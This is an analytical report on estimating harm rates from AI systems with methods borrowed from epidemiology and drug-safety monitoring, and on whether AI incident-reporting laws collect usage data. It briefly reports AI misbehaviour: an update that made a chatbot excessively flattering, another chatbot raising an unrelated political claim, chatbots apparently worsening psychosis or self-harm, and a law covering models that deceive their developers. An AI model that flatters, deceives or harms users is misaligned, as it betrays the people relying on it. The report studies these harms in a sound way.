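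Even with that number, we would have to choose whether to measure harm per decision or per person. Suppose 1,000 people each apply for 40 jobs and the software wrongly rejects 400 of the 40,000 applications, or 1 percent. If the errors fall on different people, 400 applicants each lose one chance. If every employer uses the same software and it makes the same mistake each time, the rate per decision is still 1 percent, but ten applicants lose all 40 of their chances.

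Epidemiologists face this problem too, and they choose the unit to fit the question. Hospitals often report urinary infections from catheters per 1,000 days of catheter use. According to *Strategies to prevent catheter-associated urinary tract infections in acute-care hospitals*, one programme reduced this rate on general wards from 2.4 to 0.8. But if a ward halves its infections by using half as many catheters, its rate per catheter-day stays the same, while its rate per patient-day halves. The first rate is useful for judging how well nurses look after catheters, and the second for judging how safe the ward is.

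The lack of a common unit of exposure weakens comparisons of harm rates but doesn't make them impossible. It doesn't affect the severity share, which is calculated without exposure.

### Harm that would have happened anyway

A well-chosen denominator still can't show that AI caused the harms in the numerator. Santoro points out that this requires a comparison with patients who received care without AI. No test can show that a chatbot contributed to a death the way a swab can show that a patient has a virus. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, a review of news coverage, found at least three suicides or suicide attempts in which relatives or clinicians believed a chatbot had played a part. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* explains that such a judgement is about what would have happened without the AI,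 which may be impossible to know.

Coincidence matters more as a product gains users. According to *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, the American suicide rate in 2022 was 14.2 per 100,000 people. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that chatbots had about 243 million weekly users in the United States by December 2025. At the national rate, about 34,500 of them would die by suicide in a year even if chatbots had no effect.

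The 243 million is probably too high, because it can count someone who uses two chatbots twice. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of 1,163 American adults in which 57 percent used generative AI for at least one personal purpose. That share would be about 148 million adults, with about 21,000 expected suicides. Both this suicide total and the one based on 243 million are far larger than the six individual self-harm cases that Mengesha and colleagues found in the AI Incident Database for 2025.

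A small effect would be very hard to detect against this background. If chatbots raised the suicide rate among 148 million users by 1 percent, they would cause about 210 more deaths a year. Chance alone could move the total by about 290 in either direction. The national rate also rose by 5 percent between 2020 and 2022, or about 1,000 more deaths in a group this size. ChatGPT appeared only at the end of that period.

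The right background rate also depends on who is using the chatbot. About 13.2 million American adults report serious thoughts of suicide, according to *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* reports that about 49,000 Americans died by suicide in 2023. If everyone who died had belonged to the group with such thoughts, that group's rate would be about 370 per 100,000, or 26 times the national rate. An analyst might then expect up to 3,700 deaths a year by coincidence among a million people who confide such thoughts to a chatbot, instead of the 142 expected at the national rate.

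Coincidental deaths can reverse the usual bias in the recorded rate. Suppose a hypothetical chatbot with 100 million users contributes to five suicides a year, three of which reach a database. Another 14,200 users die by suicide for unrelated reasons. If relatives wrongly blame the chatbot for one in every thousand of those deaths, and editors accept the reports, the database has 14 false cases and three real ones. The recorded rate is then more than three times the true rate, even though the database is missing two of the five real cases.

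To estimate how many people would fall ill by coincidence after vaccination, researchers multiply the normal rate of an illness by the number of people vaccinated and the length of time after the injection. They then compare this estimate with the number of cases observed. *The Expected Number of Background Disease Events during Mass Immunization in China* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2013) estimates that among 10 million vaccinated people, 7.71 would develop Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, within six weeks by coincidence. If doctors found 20 cases, the vaccine might have caused about 12 of them, but nobody could tell which ones.

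This method can easily raise false alarms. *Bias, Precision and Timeliness of Historical (Background) Rate Comparison Methods* tested it on illnesses that the vaccines were known not to cause, and most analyses wrongly signalled a risk for 20 to 100 percent of them. They missed at most 20 percent of the artificial risks added to the data, but even the smallest of those was a 50 percent increase. Correcting the false alarms made the method miss more real risks.

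Applying it to chatbots would be harder still. A vaccination has a date, so researchers can choose a period after it in which to look for harm. *RSV Vaccination Programme for Older Adults*, a Scottish study, used the first 28 days for most illnesses and the first week for seizures. Someone who talks to a chatbot every day has no such period. The comparison also needs a count of every suicide among users, whatever the suspected cause. An incident database contains only the deaths that someone blamed on AI, so it makes no sense to subtract 21,000 expected deaths from six recorded ones.

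Medical records avoid some of these problems. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the notes of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at an American medical centre. They found 28 patients (0.013 percent) with a psychotic disorder whose chatbot use had apparently made their symptoms worse. They judged that the chatbot had brought on new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three of these cases, and had amplified existing symptoms in 18.

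Bergson and colleagues say their estimate converges with OpenAI's finding that 0.07 percent of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but the two figures don't support each other. Bergson and colleagues estimate the share of psychiatric patients, over more than three years, whose notes connect a chatbot with worsening psychosis. OpenAI's figure is a weekly share of ordinary users and includes people whose symptoms have nothing to do with ChatGPT. The patient estimate also depends on whether clinicians asked about AI and wrote down the answer.

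The way researchers find cases can even change who seems to be at risk. Of the 28 hospital patients, 25 had taken psychiatric medication before. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 reports submitted through a survey, of which only 32 percent mentioned previous mental illness. A hospital's psychiatric records naturally contain people with psychiatric histories, while someone filling in a survey may not mention theirs.

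### One fault, many victims

Most confidence intervals assume that events are independent, but one faulty chatbot update can affect millions of conversations at once. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* gives two examples from 2025. In April, an OpenAI update made the GPT-4o model excessively flattering, apparently because several changes that had each looked beneficial combined badly. In May, a change to the standing instructions of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up an alleged genocide of white South Africans in unrelated conversations.

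Suppose an analyst has counted 100 harms and wants to know how many to expect in another period like this one. The uncertainty depends on how many separate failures produced the harms:

| Separate failures | Victims of each | Total harms | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 81 to 122 |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 61 to 154 |
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 32 to 233 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 3 to 557 |

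The number of harms is the same in every row, but an analyst who has seen only one failure knows very little about how often failures happen. These intervals also assume that every failure has the same number of victims, and the true uncertainty is larger if that number varies.

The severity share becomes less certain too. If 40 of the 100 harms are severe and all are independent, the interval runs from about 30 to 50 percent. If they come in groups of m, and ρ measures how similar the harms within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, the variance grows by a factor that statisticians call the design effect:

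Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With groups of 20 and a ρ of 0.5, the factor is 10.5 and the interval becomes about 3.2 times as wide, from roughly 9 to 71 percent. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* notes that reports often lack the technical details needed to tell similar failures apart, so an analyst may not know which harms to group together.

One large entry can also dominate a total. Mengesha and colleagues found 21 entries in the AI Incident Database for 2025 about scams that used deepfakes to promote investments. Their software estimated that these entries contained between 23 and 970,166 harms.

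Shared failures can bias the severity share if large failures are easier to notice, though they don't by themselves. Suppose each victim has a 1 percent chance of prompting a report, and one report is enough to get the failure into the database. A failure with one victim then has a 1 percent chance of inclusion, and a failure with 100 victims has a 63 percent chance. Out of 1,000 small failures and ten large ones, the database will include about ten small ones and six large ones. Large failures make up 1 percent of all failures but 39 percent of the entries. This is the same bias as in the case fatality rate, with the number of victims in place of severity.

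Epidemiologists often deal with clustered cases, since one batch of contaminated food can make hundreds of people ill. They can count outbreaks separately from patients and widen their uncertainty intervals to allow for the clustering. Abraham and colleagues borrow another type of model from epidemiology, which separates a steady background level of disease from sudden surges, but they warn that their results describe patterns in reporting, not the true rate of incidents. Clustering therefore weakens estimates but doesn't invalidate them, as long as someone knows which harms had the same cause.

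### Rates for systems that change

Mengesha and colleagues estimate that chatbots replied poorly in 33 percent of relevant conversations in 2025. This figure is an average across model versions whose assumed rates ranged from 60 down to 8 percent, and no version of ChatGPT had an assumed rate of 33 percent. The average reflects how many people used each version more than it reflects the safety of the version available at the end of the year.

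Reporting delay makes this worse. Suppose a company replaces a model that causes ten harms per million uses with a model that causes one, and people use each model a million times a month. If every harm takes three months to reach a database, 30 harms will enter the database in the new model's first three months, all from the old model. Dividing those 30 harms by the new model's 3 million uses gives a rate ten times too high.

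Viruses change, as AI models do. Laboratories can sequence samples to identify which variant infected a patient, and epidemiologists can then estimate a fatality rate for each variant. Identifying the version should be easier for AI, because a company can log which version produced each reply. But news reports often give only the product's name, and some users choose an older model instead of the default. An incident that lasts for months may also involve several versions.

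The hospital study shows how hard it is to assign harms to a model version afterwards. Bergson and colleagues report that 24 of their 28 cases entered the records after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, but only 15 of the 28 records named ChatGPT. About 57 percent of the study period also came after the release, so about 16 of the 28 cases would be expected after it even if chatbot use had stayed constant. Use grew quickly, and ChatGPT's weekly users rose from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025. Bergson and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't establish whether GPT-4o was to blame.

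Parikh and colleagues also point out that a chatbot adapts to each user, so two people who use the same version for an hour a day may have completely different conversations. A harm rate for one version is therefore still an average over many different exposures, much as a virus's fatality rate is an average over old and young people, whom it affects differently.

Parikh and colleagues suggest that researchers take advantage of sudden updates by treating them as natural experiments. A new variant takes weeks or months to spread, but a company can change its chatbot for millions of people in a day. If harms rise sharply just after an update, while user numbers and news coverage stay about the same, the update is a likely cause. A rate that combines several versions is useless for judging the current one, but calculating a separate rate for each version would solve most of the problem.

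### Attacks that leave no record

The harm rate of an attack tool could be defined as the share of attempts that succeed, but attempts are hard to count because attackers don't announce them and many victims never notice the ones that fail. Mengesha and colleagues had this problem when they asked how many large financial firms suffer data breaches after cyberattacks that use AI. They defined exposure as every such attack, including failed and undetected ones, and found no combination of sources that measured it.

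The Verizon data on these firms cover mostly successful attacks, with only about 17 incidents without a confirmed breach in the first year and two in the second. Large banks around the world surely stopped more than two attacks in a year, so the data probably undercount failed attacks.

No source separated attacks that used AI from those that didn't, either, so Mengesha and colleagues assumed that practically all sophisticated attacks on the sector now use it. That may be reasonable, but it means the data can't show whether attacks with AI succeed more often than attacks without it.

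Companies that provide AI models can see part of what is missing from public incident databases. Verizon's 2026 report includes Anthropic's data on 793 confirmed attackers who had broken Anthropic's rules. The median attacker had asked for help with about 15 different techniques. The data cover only attackers whom one company caught, so skilled ones may be underrepresented.

Case fatality logic can't give a success rate without the number of attempts. Epidemiologists don't know how often each person breathes in a virus either, so they divide infections by residents. An analyst could similarly divide breaches by the number of large financial firms, which Mengesha and colleagues put at 1,500 to 2,500 worldwide. The researchers suggest that government authorities may have enough breach reports for a calculation.

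A rate per firm measures something different, however. Suppose AI helps attackers double their attempts from 10,000 to 20,000 a year, while better defences halve the success rate from 1 to 0.5 percent. There are 100 breaches in both years, so the rate per firm is unchanged. An insurer needs to know that rate, but it does not show the growth in attacks or the improvement in defences.

The same problem affects scams. About 249 million American adults use the internet, and this number has been stable since 2023, so dividing the number of deepfake scams by it gives a rate with almost the same trend as the count. Attackers also choose their targets, so when one firm improves its security, they may move to a weaker one. A falling rate at one group of firms therefore doesn't necessarily mean less harm overall.

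### People who never used the system

Everyone who catches a virus belongs to the population exposed to it, but the people harmed by an AI system can be different from the people who use it. Li and colleagues found that most of the 499 generative AI incidents they studied harmed people who had not used the system. Harms to autonomy, many of which were impersonations, affected someone other than the user in all but one case. An earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving many kinds of AI found that the great majority harmed the person using the system. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI.

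In 2023, students at a secondary school in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to make fake nude images of female classmates from ordinary photographs. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* uses this case to show that controls on an app's users can't protect people who never open it. The number of users is also a poor guide to the risk these people face. If 1,000 users of the app made fakes of 200 girls at schools with 20,000 girls in total, there would be one victim for every five users, which describes how people use the app, but a girl's risk of being a victim would be one in a hundred.

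Sometimes the exposed population is easy to identify. The same paper describes an AI system at a school near Baltimore that mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, after which armed police handcuffed him. The student was not a user in any ordinary sense, but the school could count the students its cameras watched.

Parikh and colleagues suggest borrowing from research on air pollution, which distinguishes the pollution in an area from the amount each person breathes in. They call direct use of AI "personal" exposure. "Ambient" exposure includes having an algorithm rank your news or assess your insurance claim, which can happen to someone who has never used a chatbot. They compare relying on platform data to studying the effects of smoking using data only from cigarette buyers.

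The formulas still work when AI harms third parties, but they need a different denominator. Such harm is also a problem for studies that compare users with non-users, because the comparison will show no effect if AI-generated misinformation harms both groups equally.

### Harms with no event to count

Some harms build up so gradually, or spread over so many people, that there is no case to detect. Incident 348 in the AI Incident Database concerns YouTube's recommendations, which allegedly showed more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the result of the American election. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* says it is unclear whether the recommendations directly harmed any individual viewer, but identifies a danger to society.

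Case fatality logic doesn't apply to small harms spread across many people, because it assumes that a complete list of harms exists and that the database is missing most of them. If a million people each become slightly more distrustful, better reporting will not produce a million incidents. An analyst could set a threshold for how much distrust counts as harm, but the number of cases would then depend mainly on that threshold.

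Epidemiologists study slow harms such as those from air pollution by comparing groups of people with different levels of exposure, without identifying each victim. Parikh and colleagues outline a similar study of chatbots and depression. Researchers would recruit teenagers aged 13 to 17 never diagnosed with depression, record their chatbot use for a year through questionnaires and app logs, and count how many became depressed. They would have to adjust for earlier mental health, family income and social media use.

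Teenagers who are already becoming depressed may turn to chatbots for support, which would make chatbots look more harmful than they are. The chatbot might also change during the year. Even so, such a study would include teenagers whose depression nobody had connected with AI, and others who used chatbots without harm. Parikh and colleagues found no nationally representative survey that links AI use to later health.

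## Is drug safety reporting a closer model, and do AI reporting laws follow it?

If someone has a seizure after starting a new medicine, usually no test can show whether the medicine caused it. Drug regulators face many of the problems that weaken the comparison between AI harms and infections. They collect reports of suspected side effects without knowing how many people took the drug, how many cases went unreported, or how many would have happened without the drug.

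### Reports without a count of users

In the United States, drug manufacturers must pass on the reports they receive to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), while doctors and patients can choose whether to report. The FDA publishes the reports in a database called the Adverse Event Monitoring System, where it warns that "Rates of occurrence cannot be established with reports".

The wording for medical devices is broader. In *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*, the FDA says device reports are not intended to be used to "evaluate rates of adverse events", track changes in those rates, or compare devices. The agency explains that many events go unreported, reports contain errors, nobody has verified the cause, and the database lacks data on how often people use each device.

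FDA also tells users of its drug data that publicity and the time a product has been on the market can influence reporting. *Bias in Spontaneous Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Japan* cites earlier studies in which serious reactions were more likely than mild ones to be reported. Drug databases therefore overrepresent serious reactions, as lists of disease cases overrepresent severe cases.

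Some of the devices in the FDA's database use AI. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, studied 943 reports about such devices from 2010 to 2023. Of these, 857 (91 percent) described malfunctions, 84 described injuries and two described deaths. In both deaths, the person who contacted the manufacturer had not blamed the device.

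The reporting rule explains the high share of malfunctions. A manufacturer must report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would probably cause death or serious injury. The device database therefore includes many failures that an AI incident database would leave out.

Two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, account for 63 percent of the reports. Babic and colleagues point out that these products may be widely used or their makers unusually careful about reporting. Nobody can tell which explanation is right without a count of how often the products are used.

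A lack of reports is equally hard to interpret. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched the FDA's reports and safety notices from 18 European countries for 903 AI devices. They found no reports or notices for 826 of the devices, but 22 of those had been recalled, about half of the 43 recalls in the study. The search relied on the names of devices and manufacturers, so it may have missed some reports.

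Some AI faults can't appear in a report about one patient. Suppose a device estimates that each of 100 patients has an 80 percent chance of having a disease, but only 30 have it. Babic and colleagues note that the device is clearly wrong about the group, but no individual result proves a malfunction, because each patient could have been among the 20 percent expected not to have the disease.

### Comparing reports with other reports

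Drug researchers can look for warning signs without knowing how many people took a drug. They check whether one side effect makes up an unusually large share of that drug's reports, usually with a measure called the reporting odds ratio (ROR).

Melamed, Parsi‐Zahabi and colleagues (2026), in *Semaglutide and Panic Attacks*, used it to compare semaglutide, sold as Ozempic and Wegovy, with dulaglutide, a related diabetes drug. The FDA's reports from 2018 to 2024 give this two-by-two table:

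| | Panic attack | Any other side effect | Total reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semaglutide | 87 | 33,180 | 33,267 |
| Dulaglutide | 28 | 54,254 | 54,282 |

The ROR is the odds that a semaglutide report concerns a panic attack, divided by the same odds for dulaglutide:

ROR = (87 / 33,180) / (28 / 54,254) = 5.08

Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 3.32 to 7.78. Researchers commonly treat an ROR as a signal if the whole interval lies above 1 and there are at least three reports of the side effect. A signal means the question deserves a proper study.

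The method can do without the number of users because that number cancels. As with AI incidents, each count is exposure times the harm rate times the inclusion probability. For one drug, with p for panic attacks and o for other side effects:

Panic reports / other reports = (E × h_p × a_p) / (E × h_o × a_o) = (h_p / h_o) × (a_p / a_o)

The ROR divides this by the same quantity for the other drug. If one drug is famous and all its side effects are three times as likely to be reported, the factor of three cancels too. It doesn't cancel if only its panic attacks are more likely to be reported, and the remaining error is the same selection odds ratio that distorted the comparison between the famous firm and the obscure one.

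Here is an invented example with two chatbots. Chatbot B has ten reports of self-harm and 90 of other harms. The table shows what might happen to the reports about chatbot A:

| Chatbot A, compared with B | Self-harm reports | Other reports | ROR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same harms, same publicity | 10 | 90 | 1 |
| Same harms, three times as likely to be reported | 30 | 270 | 1 |
| Three times as many harms of every kind | 30 | 270 | 1 |
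| Same harms, but self-harm three times as likely to be reported | 30 | 90 | 3 |
| Three times as many cases of self-harm | 30 | 90 | 3 |

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) correctly isn't raised by a chatbot's general fame, but it also isn't raised when a chatbot is three times as dangerous in every way. Nor can it distinguish a real excess of self-harm cases involving chatbot A from extra reports that appear because a lawsuit led journalists to look for such cases.

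Something similar probably happened with semaglutide. In July 2023, European regulators began reviewing reports of suicidal thoughts among people taking it and related drugs. Panic attacks rose from 6.7 per 10,000 semaglutide reports in 2018–2022 to 42 per 10,000 in 2023–2024. When Melamed and colleagues adjusted the ROR for age, sex and the reason for taking the drug, it fell from 5.08 to 2.82. In reports from before July 2023, the adjusted ROR was 1.38, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.75.

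They call this pattern consistent with notoriety bias, the increase in reports that follows publicity. That explanation seems likely, but the interval is also compatible with a real increase in panic attacks. The people taking semaglutide may also have changed as the drug became popular for weight loss. More than half of its reports recorded neither diabetes nor weight as the reason for taking it.

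### How prescription records supply the denominator

Reports in the World Health Organization's database can make semaglutide look dangerous or protective on suicide risk, depending on the event and the comparison. *Disproportionality Analysis From World Health Organization Data on Semaglutide, Liraglutide, and Suicidality* (Schoretsanitis, Weiler and colleagues, 2024) found 94 reports of suicidal thoughts with semaglutide. The ROR for suicidal thoughts was 1.45 compared with all other drugs and 5.56 compared with the diabetes drug dapagliflozin. For all suicidal and self-injurious events combined, it was 0.55 compared with all other drugs.

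The FDA then analysed data that included people with no side effects. FDA (2026) combined 91 placebo-controlled trials, covering 107,910 patients in total, and found no increase in suicidal thoughts or behaviour among those who took semaglutide or a related drug.

It also used insurance claims. When a patient fills a prescription, the pharmacy bills the insurer, which gives researchers the drug and the date. If the patient is later treated for self-harm, the hospital sends another bill. These bills are sent whether or not anyone suspects the drug, so researchers can count the harms among everyone who started it and compare them with harms among similar people who started a different one.

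The FDA's claims study covered 2.2 million people with type 2 diabetes. Sentinel Initiative's *Glucagon-Like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists & Intentional Self-Harm* gives 1.13 cases of self-harm per 1,000 person-years for semaglutide's class of drugs and 1.22 for the class that includes dapagliflozin. (A person-year is one person followed for one year.) After adjustment, the risk with semaglutide's class was 0.93 times the risk with the other class, with an interval from 0.81 to 1.08. Claims miss suicidal thoughts that never lead to treatment, and this comparison left out people without diabetes. The FDA still found the study and the trials sufficient to ask manufacturers in January 2026 to remove the suicide warning from their weight-loss drugs.

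Claims are much less useful if researchers take only the denominator from them. McAnena, McClennen and Gala (2026), in *Increasing adverse event reports coincide with declining Medicare billings for interspinous devices*, divided FDA reports about a type of spinal implant by the number of implant procedures billed to Medicare, the American insurance programme mainly for older people:

| Year | Reports | Medicare procedures | Reports per 100 procedures |
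|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2 | 20,027 | 0.01 |
| 2020 | 205 | 18,327 | 1.1 |
| 2022 | 310 | 10,682 | 2.9 |

McAnena and colleagues describe the change from 2019 to 2022 as a 290 percent increase, but their figures show a 290-fold increase. Most of it probably doesn't reflect a change in safety, because reports rose a hundredfold in a single year. Some reports may also concern implants from earlier years. If so, dividing by the current year's number of procedures would overstate the rate as procedures became rarer, whereas a crude CFR understates the fatality rate in a growing epidemic.

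McAnena and colleagues acknowledge that awareness and reporting habits may have changed. They had a real measure of exposure, but dividing reports by it still gives only the recorded rate, h × a. The claims study of self-harm avoided this problem because it also took the harms from bills.

### Does this fit AI incidents better?

Drug safety reporting is a better model than case fatality for how AI incident data arise. Both drug reports and AI incident reports depend on somebody suspecting a product and deciding to tell others. Some of the suspicions are wrong, publicity changes the number of reports, and uses that went well are not recorded. A CFR is calculated from people who have tested positive and needs no count of the wider population. It is the better model only for the severity share, which is also a fraction of recorded events.

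The ROR would be hard to use on today's AI databases because they contain so few incidents. The AI Incident Database had two matching chatbot self-harm incidents out of 233 in 2024 and 12 out of 362 in 2025. Treating the two years like two drugs gives an ROR of about 4, but the interval runs from 0.9 to 18, so even this sixfold rise in the count would not qualify as a signal. Editors would also need to label harms consistently, as drug regulators do with a standard medical vocabulary.

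A bigger difference is in the next step, where AI has no equivalent of the pharmacy bill. A chatbot company knows who used its product and when, but not who later went to hospital, and hospitals rarely record chatbot use. The two sets of records would have to be linked, with safeguards for privacy. Linking records wouldn't work for a deepfake scam, because the victim never had an account with the company that made the tool. Hospital AI is more promising where an insurer pays separately for each AI analysis, but *From model failure to system harm*, a review of AI safety in healthcare, found no single estimate of harm based on a denominator.

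### What AI reporting rules ask for

A law could require companies to disclose how much people use their systems. The main AI reporting rules and proposals don't:

| Rule or proposal | Who reports | Severity threshold | What becomes public | Duty to disclose use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incident | No duty to publish reports | No |
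| EU AI Act, Articles 72 and 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incident | No duty to publish reports | No |
| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incident | Yearly anonymised summary, from 2027 | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Similar to California's | Yearly report by a state office | No |
| OECD common reporting framework | Anyone who adopts it | None; severity is one of the details recorded | Depends on who adopts it | No |
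| NIST AI 800-4 | Nobody; it is a research report | None | Not applicable | No |
| US bill H.R. 9333 | Anyone, voluntarily | None apparent | A national database | No |

The EU defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death, serious harm to someone's health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Article 55 has applied since August 2025, and a recent set of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, did not delay the duties on general-purpose models, according to the National Law Review.

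Articles 72 and 73 cover high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or border control. The high-risk rules were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The reporting articles are in a different part of the Act, but they will have little effect until the law treats systems as high-risk.

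Article 73 requires providers to report incidents. Article 72 comes closer to collecting exposure data, because it requires them to gather data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime. Providers could easily include the number of uses, but the article doesn't require them to count or publish it. The amendments also put the AI Office, the EU body that oversees general-purpose models, in charge of supervising systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and the office will receive some serious incident reports, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This could put more reports in one place, but it wouldn't add the denominator needed to calculate a harm rate.

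Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, shows that such a duty is possible. It requires online platforms and search engines to publish their average monthly users in the EU at least every six months. That figure would be a crude denominator for chatbots, because someone who asks one question a month would count the same as someone who talks to a chatbot for hours a day.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a much higher threshold. The "critical safety incidents" that developers must report include harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law ties to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. They also include loss of control over a model or theft of its weights, if death or injury results, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. Developers normally have 15 days to report to the state's emergency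 services office. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives them 72 hours.

The OECD framework is a shared form for describing incidents, with 29 items, seven of them mandatory. It would make reports from different countries easier to combine, but a form about one incident can't show how many uses caused no harm. NIST AI 800-4, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, discusses the difficulties of monitoring AI systems after release and creates no reporting duty. Santoro concluded in April 2026 that neither the EU's rules nor the OECD's framework had solved the denominator problem.

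H.R. 9333, the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026), would direct NIST to run a voluntary reporting programme. Quiver Quantitative's *H.R. 9333* describes a broad definition of a flaw that covers vulnerabilities, failures, misuse and accidents. The programme could therefore collect minor problems that the state laws don't cover. But voluntary reports depend on who chooses to submit them, so the database would have the same weaknesses as the FDA's.

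### Severity-dependent detection by law

When a law requires reports only of harms above a severity threshold, milder harms have no chance of being included, however well companies comply. Suppose the law covers the earlier hypothetical system, which caused 1,000 harms, ten of them severe, and the company reports nine of those ten. Severe harms would make up 100 percent of the official list but only 1 percent of all the harms the system caused.

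California's threshold would probably exclude most of the incidents in AI incident databases. A suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot is a death, but it doesn't involve stolen weights or a catastrophe, and it probably isn't a loss of control in the law's sense. A deepfake scam that costs a pensioner her savings is even further from the threshold. California could therefore receive no reports even if thousands of serious harms had occurred.

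A threshold can help in estimating the rate of severe harm, though. Nine reports from 10 million uses give 0.9 severe harms per million, close to the true rate of 1. A strict duty to report a narrow class of harms can produce a nearly complete count, which a usage figure would turn into a useful rate. High coverage is possible in other fields. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that American aviation authorities received reports of 91 percent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft.

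The reporting threshold could also depend on what harm might have occurred, as it does for medical device malfunctions. A company would then report a chatbot's dangerous advice even if the user ignored it. The share of reports involving serious harm would no longer be 100 percent by design, but it would depend heavily on how companies judged the harm that could have occurred.

### The case against wider duties

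Collecting more reports costs money. The FDA's seven databases cost about $37 million a year to run, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA moves to quickly replace adverse event reporters*, and that doesn't include the time companies spend investigating complaints. Much of this effort may produce little useful information. Babic and colleagues found that 73 percent of the AI device reports didn't show whether the person reporting was a health professional, and none gave the location of the event. A rule that covered every wrong chatbot answer would overwhelm regulators with similarly incomplete reports.

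This is a good argument against lowering the threshold for individual reports, but a weak one against disclosing how much a system is used. Companies already count their users and conversations to run and bill for their services. Reporting a quarterly total would take far less work than investigating thousands of minor complaints.

Confidentiality is a stronger objection to disclosing usage figures, because rivals could learn which products and countries are growing. The FDA removes trade secrets from the device reports it publishes, and an AI regulator could do the same or publish usage in broad bands. If a company's published band were 10 to 20 million uses, its harm rate would be uncertain by a factor of two, which is much better than having no denominator.

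Companies also fear that reports will help people sue them. Reed Smith's *FDA AEMS what the real time adverse event dashboard means for litigators* warns that the new public dashboard gives plaintiffs' experts another tool. Under American rules, a device report isn't necessarily an admission that the device caused the harm, but lawyers can still use it. Wei and Heim add that companies won't volunteer reports to an agency that might fine them. They suggest separate systems for learning from incidents and for holding companies responsible. A usage total carries less legal risk because it describes no injury, although a high harm rate calculated from it could still embarrass a company.

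The hardest problem is making the total detailed enough to be useful. A chatbot's total conversations are a poor denominator for self-harm rates if most of them are about code. Santoro wants healthcare figures broken down by race, gender, insurance status and type of care, because an average can hide a group that suffers more harm. A similar breakdown for chatbots would require companies to classify private conversations and perhaps infer sensitive facts about users. Regulators could begin with total use by product and model version, which requires neither, and ask for finer categories only where a signal justifies the intrusion.
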